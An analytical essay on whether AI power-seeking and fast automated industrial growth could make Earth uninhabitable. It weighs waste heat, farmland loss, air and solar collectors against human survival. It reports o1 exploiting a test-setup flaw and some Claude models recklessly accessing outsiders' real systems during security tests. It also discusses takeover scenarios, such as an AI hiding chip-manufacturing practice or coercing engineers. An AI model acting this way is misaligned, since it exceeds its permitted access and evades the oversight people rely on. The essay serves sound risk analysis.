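A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) is often cited on the other side. Roughly, they take a set of possible outcomes and shuffle the rewards among them in every possible way. Under most shuffles, an agent does better by moving to where it has more options. Being shut down leaves it only one option, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now head for Dreamland, which would be an easy fix for the danger. If that sounds absurd because a clever agent wouldn't care how many sheep there are, then the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

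Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, and proves that on several versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose more power. But he also proves that many choices cannot be ranked this way.

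His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, and this example uses four. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to one half and leaves each of the rest at one sixth. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first option, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only five chances in six. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third. Which option confers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which the convergence thesis was supposed to let people ignore.

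The problem shrinks as power becomes absolute. Whatever an agent's goals, being able to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of total control than about one with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out options such as a quiet life. He also allows that an agent might be averse to seizing power.

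Side-effect extinction by a single AI involves the kind of agent for which Tarsney finds the thesis most useful. It is reasonable to expect such an agent to have the appetite in premise 1 by default, though this is far from proven for real machines. None of these proofs shows that the agent would also be indifferent to people, and the best place to look for evidence on that is the behaviour of systems that people have trained.

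### How trained systems behave

Simple systems have often harmed things their designers cared about. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a place with plenty of them. When researchers moved it to new surroundings, it cut down the forest there. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad doubts that language models are prone to such crude mistakes. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The model refused to consider the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a badly worded goal need not lead to disaster. But a model's answer to a question about a monstrous plan is weak evidence of how it will act halfway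 through a job, when the easiest way to continue involves taking or damaging something that belongs to somebody else.

Yudkowsky relies on a case of that sort from 2024. While OpenAI was testing its model o1 on a computer-security exercise, the program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. o1 searched the test network, found a mistake in the setup that let it control the exercise from outside, and used that to get the answer. OpenAI reported that its systems had stayed secure. The model had gone beyond the exercise as designed, but its assignment was more or less to find unexpected ways in.

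Anthropic was harsher about its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. During security tests, some Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These models were far more capable than the tree-chopper and gave too little weight to people outside the task, much as premise 1 supposes. Neither they nor o1 showed the unlimited demand for energy and matter that the premise also assumes. Security tests are poorly suited to revealing such a demand, because more resources are of no further use to a model once it has passed the test.

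## How fast automated industry could grow

Labour is the main limit on how fast industry grows today. A country can't double its workforce the way a company can double its order of machines, so its output usually rises by only a few percent a year. Premise 3, that automated industry can grow to planetary scale, depends on machines removing this limit by building more machines to do the work.

### What has to run without people

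A robot arm that assembles other robot arms does only the last step of making them. Each new arm needs copper motor windings, steel castings, gears and control chips. The copper comes from mines and smelters, and the smelters run on electricity from power stations that also contain steel and copper. Trains and trucks move the materials, builders put up the factory, and repair crews keep everything working. The AI that steers the arm also needs chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. A production loop is closed only when it includes all these industries and machines can do every job in them.

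Much of today's economy can stay outside the loop. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that such an economy could grow just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

Industry could grow fast before it is fully automated. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This assumes they can learn the new work. But as long as the economy needed people for that task, it could not keep running if they died out.

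Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that, because of this dependence, the AI would probably doom itself too. Power stations need spare parts, and the processors in data centres last about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to replace them exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

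AI Impacts answered that the AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but unless it practised first, it would be risking its survival on untested skills. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might persuade or enslave the people with the skills, but they are scattered around the world. An AI that didn't care about surviving would probably lack the long-term goals that were supposed to make it seize resources.

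A reader objected that the essay overstates the difficulty by missing obvious partial solutions. With no humans left to supply, the AI would need only a small part of today's grid and could use the rest for spare parts. It could also stockpile chips beforehand or switch to older designs that are easier to make. These measures would give it some years to build a much smaller industrial base that can sustain itself. An early massacre would therefore be very risky for the AI, but the essay's argument doesn't rule one out.

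The argument has more force against side-effect extinction, because it applies even if nobody plans anything. If construction ruins the farmland while machines still depend on human miners and engineers, the famine also halts the construction. Automated industry could then kill everyone only if the damage already done was enough to kill the survivors. Otherwise, it would first have to become able to run and expand without human workers.

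### What sets the doubling time

If output doubles at regular intervals, its size after a time *t* is

P(t) = P<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

where P<sub>0</sub> is the output at the start and *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 25 years, output grows by about a third in a decade. With a doubling time of one year, it grows 1,024-fold.

The doubling time depends on how long a factory takes to produce its own worth in factories, where "factory" stands for the whole loop, including mines and power stations. Suppose that $100 billion worth of automated industry produces $69 billion worth of new industry each year after repairs. At that rate it needs about 17 months to produce its own worth. But the new plants start producing as well, so if each goes to work immediately, the total doubles in 12 months. (In general, *d* is about 0.69 times the time a factory needs to produce its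 own worth, 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2.)

Building delays and consumption both lengthen the doubling time. An industry that would otherwise double in 12 months takes about 19 months if every new plant takes a year to build. If there is no building delay but its owners consume half the output, it takes 24 months.

The doubling time can also change as industry grows. If the first doubling takes a year and better methods make each later one 20 percent shorter than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If shortages instead make each one 20 percent longer, ten doublings take about 26 years.

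### Estimates

Binder based his estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers ore, electricity and machining. He used the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He then assumed that robots and chips do all the work, and used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests what it makes.

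Binder found that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the result. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories are useless without workers. Once factories can also produce robot workers, reinvesting far more becomes profitable. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in six weeks.

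The calculation assumes no new technology, which Binder considers conservative. It also assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, but he wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to that.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure in a three-stage forecast. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the system copies itself about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology cuts the doubling time to days or weeks. They base this last figure partly on experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall as producers make more of something, and partly on how fast living things reproduce.

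This table shows what these estimates would mean for thousandfold growth, or about ten doublings. A thousandfold is only a convenient benchmark, since the amount of growth that would kill humanity depends on heat, land and sunlight.

| Growth | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year, about the world economy's recent pace | 23 years | about 230 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels (Binder) | closer to 2 years than 1 | nearly 20 years |
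| Automated economy using 2017 methods (Binder) | about 1 year | about 10 years |
| Nanotechnology (Davidson and Hadshar) | days or weeks | one to several months |

Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* complained that its estimates were too low. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time, since nobody expects robots to be limited to a cheetah's speed. Another, David Manheim, argued that the very best workers may be many times better than average, so AI direction could raise output more than Davidson and Hadshar allow. The first reader is right that biology doesn't set an upper limit on growth rates. But fast-breeding organisms are small and live on food that is already there, while a factory must first turn rock into metal. The speed at which bacteria double is therefore weak evidence that anything like a steelworks could double in a week.

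The annual figure rests on much better data, but it describes the fastest growth possible with given methods, and owners may choose slower growth. Someone raised roughly this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum when sharing Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder. The poster argued that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. Binder's answer is that countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind competitors that reinvested it. He estimates that output would double every 20 months even if owners reinvested only half of it.

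### Starting from today's factories

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled what would happen if AGI arrived today, with few robots and a shortage of the machine tools needed to make more. In that scenario, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

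*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), examines manufacturing in the same start-up period. It assumes that human engineers and workers remain in charge, and sets aside the effect of robots building robots. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière think that if demand became practically unlimited at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think going above 15 million would take unusual luck.

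Much of the limit on humanoid robot production comes from the supply of reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current production of high-precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. Denain and Rivière expect that manufacturers would increase supply 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, because making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision needed to make chips.

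The Second World War is a precedent for how quickly factories can respond to sudden demand. American tank production went from growing about 2.6-fold a year to about 4.5-fold. Synthetic rubber output had been flat and began to grow more than fourfold a year, though building that industry from almost nothing still took four years. Automated industry might grow more slowly than this, since wartime governments could redirect whole economies, or faster, since no wartime product could replace the workers who made it.

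### Ores, chip plants and permits

Binder doesn't expect raw materials to stop the growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little.

That answers the worry about cost better than the worry about time. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in the ten years between planning a mine and opening it. Developers would have to start mines before the demand for them existed, or open them much faster. Opening them faster is possible to some extent, because much of the decade is spent on exploration, financing and permits rather than digging. Chip plants also take years to build, though fewer than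 mines. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

How long a factory takes to build can depend heavily on where it is. Tesla went from breaking ground to trial production in Shanghai in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take at least six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, where converting a car plant would be quicker.

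In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on human and organizational change than on what AI can do. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials that take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know whether trials could safely go faster. Kapoor and Narayanan had already set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

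Binder agrees that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion, but doesn't think they would prevent it. If one American state bans the robots, the factories go to another. If the United States abstains and China doesn't, China ends up with a vastly larger industrial base. Every country would have to keep to a worldwide agreement indefinitely, despite the enormous profits from breaking it.

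The critics' view is a strong reason to expect slow growth while elected governments issue the permits and managers decide what to buy. After a takeover, permits and managers' decisions would no longer slow growth, but mines and chip plants would still take time to build. In the version of the argument without a takeover, governments and companies stay in place, and growth depends on whether competition pushes them to change faster than they do now.

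### The position in late 2026

Computing is growing far faster than industry as a whole. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest data centre by power in November 2026. It had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch expects Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It considers such estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time.

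Computing capacity has grown faster than the construction behind it because chips have also improved. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, so computing per watt at the record sites has risen by roughly 40 percent a year.

This industry is still small, judging by its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. That is about 1 percent of the world's average electricity use. Data centres of every kind used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, and their use had grown by 12 percent a year since 2017. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres' use rose from about 270 terawatt-hours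 in 2020 to 485 in 2025, as cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*

| What is growing | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the record data centre | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | Juniewicz and You |
| Power capacity of the record data centre | 10 months | Epoch AI |
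| Electricity used by all data centres | about 6 years | calculated from Our World in Data |
| Robotic arms made each year | about 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Electricity used by the whole world | more than 23 years | calculated from Brookings |

The top three rows can't keep growing faster than the bottom one for long. If the power needed for AI chips doubled every ten months from 30 gigawatts, it would equal the world's current electricity use in under six years. Well before then, data centres could grow only as fast as people or machines built power stations and grids.

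Some of this strain is already visible. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reports the IEA's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, and he names grids rather than chips as the bottleneck. He puts the spending behind the forecast at $4 trillion. Slow grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired power, but many of those projects are still at an early stage, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Money could also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

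Robots are further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, while several hundred million people work in manufacturing. Most of those robots repeat a narrow set of movements. Denain and Rivière say that most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Production of humanoids has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base.

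People still work in every part of the loop, from mining to repair. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, some 40,000 people to build it and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run it. Those numbers are small relative to the world economy, and most of the jobs need no advanced skills. But the estimate leaves out the miners, grid engineers and chipmakers further up the supply chain. Machines would have to take over their work too before industry could continue without humans.

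## How much industry people could survive: heat, land and sunlight

Premise 4 is that industry on a planetary scale would leave the Earth unable to support human life. The best first test of this premise is waste heat, because every machine gives off heat and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, oceans included. Sunlight warms each square metre with about 238 watts on average, roughly 6,000 times as much. Waste heat hardly matters today, but after 13 doublings of power use it would exceed the heat from sunlight.

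### The heat balance

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how long an Earth-like planet stays habitable if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing. A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much power as it takes in. The radiated power rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, which physicists measure in kelvins (K) from absolute zero. (A rise of 1 K is the same as a rise of 1 °C.) Because of the fourth power, adding 1 percent to the planet's heat raises its absolute temperature by only about a quarter of 1 percent. As a formula:

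ΔT/T<sub>0</sub> = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))<sup>1/4</sup> − 1

- ΔT is the rise in the average surface temperature.
- T<sub>0</sub> is the average before the rise, 288 K (15 °C) for the Earth.
- Q is the waste heat per square metre, averaged over the whole surface.
- S is the sunlight reaching the planet, 1,360 watts per square metre facing the Sun.
- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.

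The 4 in front of Q comes from geometry, since a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light.

With today's Q of 0.04, the fraction 4Q/((1 − A)S) is 0.16/952, or 0.00017, and the formula gives a warming of 0.012 K. Greenhouse gases have already warmed the planet about a hundred times as much.

The same formula, solved in reverse, gives the waste heat needed to cause a given temperature rise. At 294 K the planet radiates 8.6 percent more power than at 288 K, and 8.6 percent of 238 watts is about 20 watts.

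| Rise | New average | Waste heat per square metre | Doublings from today | At 2 percent growth a year | At one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 21 °C | 20 watts | 9 | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 K | 27 °C | 42 watts | 10 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 K | 57 °C | 172 watts | 12 | 420 years | 12 years |

The last column uses the doubling time that Binder and *The Industrial Explosion* estimate for a fully automated economy, and it starts from the world's total energy use today. An automated industry that began with a hundredth of that energy would need almost seven more doublings to reach each threshold. If machines could do the same work with a quarter of the energy, that would delay each threshold by only two doublings.

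In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) use a similar balance to calculate when the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. They get 67 years if energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, the recent pace for data centres. A blog post about their work, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), rightly calls this an upper bound, since people would die long before water boiled. At the same growth rate, the 12 K rise in the table would take only 46 years.

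But the 67 years rest on a generous assumption. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use, of which data centres are a tiny part. If only data centres grew by 15 percent a year, they would take about 40 years just to match what the world uses now, and the 12 K rise would be more than 80 years away. (A smaller error runs the other way. Their result requires the Earth to start at about 255 K, or −18 °C, which would be its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K cuts the 67 years to 62.)

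### What the heat would do to people

A rise of 6 K is about as large as the warming since the coldest part of the last ice age, which took some 10,000 years. If the same warming happened in ten years, harvests would fail across much of the tropics and subtropics. The world stores only a few months' supply of grain, so the famine could kill billions. It would not kill everyone, because Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia would still have summers cool enough for wheat.

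At 12 K of warming, the heat itself starts to kill on a huge scale. A resting body gives off about 100 watts, and in hot weather it can shed that heat only by sweating. Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so the danger depends on the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Above a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats and dies within hours. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to exceed this limit after about 7 °C of global warming. After 11 or 12 °C, those regions would include the places where most people now live. Later laboratory tests on young adults suggest that the true limit is several degrees lower.

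People in those regions would have to live in air-conditioned buildings for part of the year, and a long power cut during extreme heat could kill most of a city's population. Still, 12 K is a threshold for mass death, not extinction, because northern Greenland, the Arctic coasts and high mountains would stay cool enough to live in, and some would become better for farming.

A rise of 42 K would bring the global average temperature to 57 °C. The hottest annual average on record for an inhabited place is about 34 °C, at Dallol in Ethiopia. Hardly anyone could survive outdoors, except possibly in the interior of Antarctica. The South Pole averages −49 °C, and adding 42 degrees gives −7 °C, about the same as the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where more than 300,000 people live. This comparison overstates the survivors' chances. In very warm climates of the past, the poles warmed more than the tropics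 did. Antarctica also has almost no soil and months of darkness each winter, and as the coldest place available, it would be a good site for machines that give off a lot of heat.

*Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which the Earth becomes too hot for humans and then the oceans boil off as coolant. The order is right, but the two events would be far apart. If industry released 172 watts of heat per square metre, people in the open would die in the first hot season. Heating and evaporating all the seawater on Earth takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules, which industry would need some 1,300 years to supply at that rate, even if all its heat went into the water.

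### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect this to cause about 3 K of warming once the oceans have finished warming. At that rate, a rise of 6 K takes about 8 watts per square metre instead of the formula's 20. Industry would reach that level after doubling seven or eight times instead of nine.

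The oceans delay warming by absorbing heat, whereas feedbacks speed it up. The delay makes little difference if industry grows slowly, but if industry doubles every year, the delay outweighs the speed-up from feedbacks. If the top 100 metres of the sea have to warm up too, the 6 K rise comes after about ten years, a year later than in the table. Neither correction changes the result much, because one or two doublings of industry have as large an effect as changing the physics by a factor of two or three.

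Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, suspect that the Earth might shift abruptly into a hostile state at a far lower level of heat than a model of gradual change predicts. They base this on general theories of complex systems and give no threshold, so their suspicion justifies wider error bars but isn't a forecast.

The formula also applies only to global averages. The centres of some large cities give off more than 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, and people live there comfortably enough because the wind carries the heat to cooler places. If industry covered the planet, the wind would have few cooler places to carry the heat to.

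### Where the power comes from

Waste heat from burning coal, oil and gas could not by itself warm the Earth to these temperatures. By the resource figures Nachtrieb and Smith collect, all the fossil fuel in the ground would last an industry at the 6 K level about two years. The carbon dioxide would do more harm than the waste heat. That much coal contains roughly 16 times the carbon now in the atmosphere. If half of it stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise about ninefold, enough to cause about 10 K of warming that would last for centuries after the machines stopped.

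Fusion, however, could supply the same industry for nearly 50 million years. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, holds 15.8 trillion exajoules. If fusion power becomes practical, running out of fuel will not stop the heating.

Solar power adds much less heat because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a solar-powered civilisation adds at most about 30 watts of heat for every 100 watts it draws from sunlight, which is the share the planet would otherwise have reflected. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so on bright desert sand they can add more heat than the electricity they deliver, while over dark forest they add very little.

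The warming that solar power can cause on Earth therefore has a limit. If collectors made the whole planet perfectly black, so that A fell to zero, the Earth would warm by about 27 K. That is more than twice the 12 K threshold, but clouds above the panels would still reflect sunlight, so the actual warming would be lower. An industry that ran on sunlight alone would be more likely to kill people through starvation than through heat.

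### Would the machines stop first?

Warming that would kill billions of people would reduce machines' output by only a few percent, so the machines' need for cooling would be unlikely to slow their growth before people died. A power station that makes steam at 850 K has an ideal efficiency of 66 percent on today's Earth, 65 percent after a rise of 12 K and 61 percent after a rise of 42 K. Solar panels lose around 0.4 percent of their output for each extra degree, or about 5 percent at 12 K. Computer chips often run at 80 °C, so air at 40 °C can still cool them. Owners would also have little incentive to stop building, because an owner who stopped would bear the whole cost while every rival shared the benefit of cooler air.

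In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1999) estimated that human technology could safely release at most about 10<sup>15</sup> watts of heat. That is about 50 times what it releases today and about seven times the power that all the world's plants capture by photosynthesis. Spread over the Earth's surface, it is 2 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by 0.6 K according to the formula, or by about 1.5 K with feedbacks. His limit would therefore keep the climate roughly as it is, and people could survive a good deal more heat than that.

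He also thought that giant sunshades in space couldn't lift the limit, because they would devastate photosynthesis. The damage would depend on how much heat they had to offset. Cancelling 20 watts per square metre would mean blocking about 9 percent of sunlight, which most crops would survive, but cancelling 172 watts would mean blocking 72 percent. If someone built a sunshade, it might let people survive two or three more doublings.

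Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment), estimated how fast grey goo, or runaway self-replicating nanomachines, could consume the biosphere. He assumed that making each kilogram of new machinery would release 100 million joules of heat. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4 °C, they would need about 20 months. If the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling, which would consume half of all living matter, could take as little as 12 days. At much higher temperatures, the living matter would start to burn.

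In this case, heat limits how fast the biosphere could be burned but not how much of it, because the biosphere is a fixed stock of fuel. Burning all of it would release about 10<sup>23</sup> joules, which would warm the oceans and land by only a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. Industry at the 6 K level would give off that much heat every four months. Freitas found the heat reassuring because satellites could detect it early and people could respond.

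Peter McCluskey found a gap in Freitas's argument. The replicators could first chop living things into pieces, which takes little energy, and digest them later. People would then lose the biosphere before much of the heat appeared. Ordinary construction can likewise remove farmland before it produces much heat, since clearing a wheat field takes far less energy than the data centre that replaces it will use.

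### Farmland

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the power needed to keep everyone alive at 800 billion watts, based on about 100 watts per human body. That is only about 4 percent of the energy people use today.

The land that supplies those 800 billion watts would be much harder for industry to ignore. Crops cover about 16 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Russia, and the sunlight on those fields carries about 3,600 times as much power as human bodies use. The gap is this large because plants store very little of the light that falls on them, fields lie bare for part of the year, and much of the harvest goes to animals, fuel and waste. If solar panels covered the same fields and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would produce almost 30 times all the power humanity uses now.

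Suppose an industry runs entirely on such panels and takes the emptiest land first. Deserts and other barren ground, about a fifth of the world's land, would be enough for between five and six doublings of today's energy use. The eighth doubling would take up all the land on Earth. At one doubling a year, industry would fill the rest of the land about two and a half years after filling the deserts. It would probably take farmland sooner than this order implies, because farmland tends to be flat, close to water and already connected to roads and ports.

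Fusion plants need far less land. At 1,000 watts per square metre of site, plants producing enough heat for the 6 K rise would cover about 7 percent of the land. The industry they powered would also need space for factories, mines and roads. Buildings and roads now take up about 1 percent of land, and if that share grew in proportion to output, it would reach 100 percent in fewer than seven doublings. Taller buildings could delay this.

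So if industry runs on solar power, it would displace farming before its heat became dangerous, while with fusion either could happen first. Losing most farmland would lead to famine within a year, and billions of people would die. But land loss is unlikely to kill everyone, because a few survivors need almost no land. A hectare of good farmland yields about five tonnes of grain a year, which is enough energy for 24 people, so ten thousand people could live on about four square kilometres. Others could fish from islands that industry didn't use. To starve the last survivors, industry would have to take or spoil practically all fertile land and every part of the sea that supports life.

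### Air

Construction might miss islands and mountain valleys, but changes to the air would still reach the people there. Machines don't breathe oxygen, so a growing industry might use it up or poison the air and still run normally.

Using up the oxygen in the atmosphere is nearly impossible. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would consume only 0.5 percent of it. Burning all the fossil fuel in Nachtrieb and Smith's table would take about another 4 percent. Making metals could add some oxygen back, since most ores are compounds of metal and oxygen. The carbon dioxide wouldn't suffocate anyone either. If all of it stayed in the air, it would make up about 0.7 percent of the atmosphere, which is unpleasant to breathe but well below the level of around 4 percent at which it becomes an immediate danger.

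Poisons are harder to rule out. During London's Great Smog of 1952, the air held a few milligrams of smoke per cubic metre, and up to 12,000 people died in a city of about eight million. If industry grew a thousandfold and stayed as dirty as it is now, the air in populated regions might be several times worse than that all year round. This would shorten most lives and kill many people quickly, but people with filters could survive, and the smoke would thin out far from its sources. To kill everyone, a pollutant would have to last for years, spread evenly around the world and be deadly at low doses. Some industrial gases, such as the fluorine compounds that chip plants use, do last and spread that way, but they are dangerous mainly because they trap heat.

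Freitas also examined "gray dust", airborne replicators that would build themselves from air and run on sunlight, eventually blocking it out. He thought they would be very difficult to design because they could use almost no elements except carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. A factory would not be limited to those elements, and it could block sunlight from much farther away.

### A darkened Sun

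If machines surround the Sun with solar collectors, they cut off sunlight everywhere on Earth at the same time. *On Eating the Sun* argues that AI far beyond human intelligence would go further and turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines, because the Sun holds far more of both than anything else nearby. The essay predicts this will happen within 10,000 years, which it presents as a cautious estimate. Its argument for the motive again rests on instrumental convergence. It doesn't describe a method, but building collectors is a much smaller project than dismantling a star.

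If the collectors doubled in number every year and were spread evenly around the Sun, the Earth would lose 1 percent of its sunlight about seven years before it lost all of it. The 1 percent loss would cool the planet by 0.7 K, though industry's waste heat might hide the cooling. A 10 percent loss would cool the planet by about 7 K, slightly more than the cooling in the last ice age, and ruin most of the world's harvests.

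Soares wrote that the Earth would freeze once the Sun was enclosed. Whether it would depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. Unless they store the energy they absorb or beam it away, they must radiate it as infrared. A shell of collectors inside the Earth's orbit that radiated equally in all directions would send the Earth about as much power as the Sun does now, so the planet could stay warm, though it would be dark. If the radiators pointed away from the Earth, the land would freeze within weeks and the surface of the sea within a year or two.

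Plants would die in either case, and almost everyone would starve within about a year, wherever they lived. Anyone still alive when the stored food ran out would need a source of energy other than the Sun.

### Shelters

In the worst heat or in darkness, extinction depends on whether people can live sealed off from the surface. Some parts of this, such as storing food and keeping a stable temperature, are surprisingly easy. A person can live for a year on about 210 kilograms of grain, and dry grain in airtight containers keeps for around 30 years. Feeding ten thousand people for 30 years would take 63,000 tonnes, roughly one large shipload. Rock conducts heat so slowly that a bunker 50 metres down would stay at its original temperature for decades while the surface baked or froze.

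After 30 years the people would have to grow their own food. Growing crops under lamps takes something like 10 kilowatts of electricity per person, so ten thousand people would need 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Nearly all of it would turn into heat inside the shelter, which would make extreme cold much easier to shelter from than extreme heat. On a frozen Earth the heat would keep the occupants warm, and they would only need good insulation. On a hot Earth they would have to pump it out into air that might be hotter than the shelter, using machinery that could never stop for long.

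Spare parts are probably the hardest problem. Lamps, pumps, filters and reactors wear out, and ten thousand people cannot run a chip plant along with everything else. They could choose simpler equipment, store replacements or scavenge from ruined cities. No group has lived in a sealed habitat for a decade, or raised children there who took over the work. Estimates of the smallest population that could last for many generations range from a few hundred people to several thousand.

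If the industry outside collapsed, people in shelters would only have to survive until the surface cooled. Waste heat stops when machines stop, so this would take years, or decades at most. If the industry kept running, the surface would never recover, and machines might mine the land above the shelters, killing the occupants as a side effect if a drill broke in. Even so, killing the last ten thousand people would be much harder than killing billions, and nobody has shown that heat alone would do it. The case for extinction is strongest if the damage is global, lasts for generations and comes too fast for anyone to build and stock a shelter.

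### Industry in orbit

Moving industry off the Earth would remove its waste heat, and most people who have studied the limit recommend this. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman discusses a machine economy that grows until it reaches physical limits. According to the episode's summary, waste heat is the hardest of these limits to engineer around and would create pressure to move activity into space. Computer chips don't much need to be on Earth, since they can send their results down by radio. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and cooling capacity.

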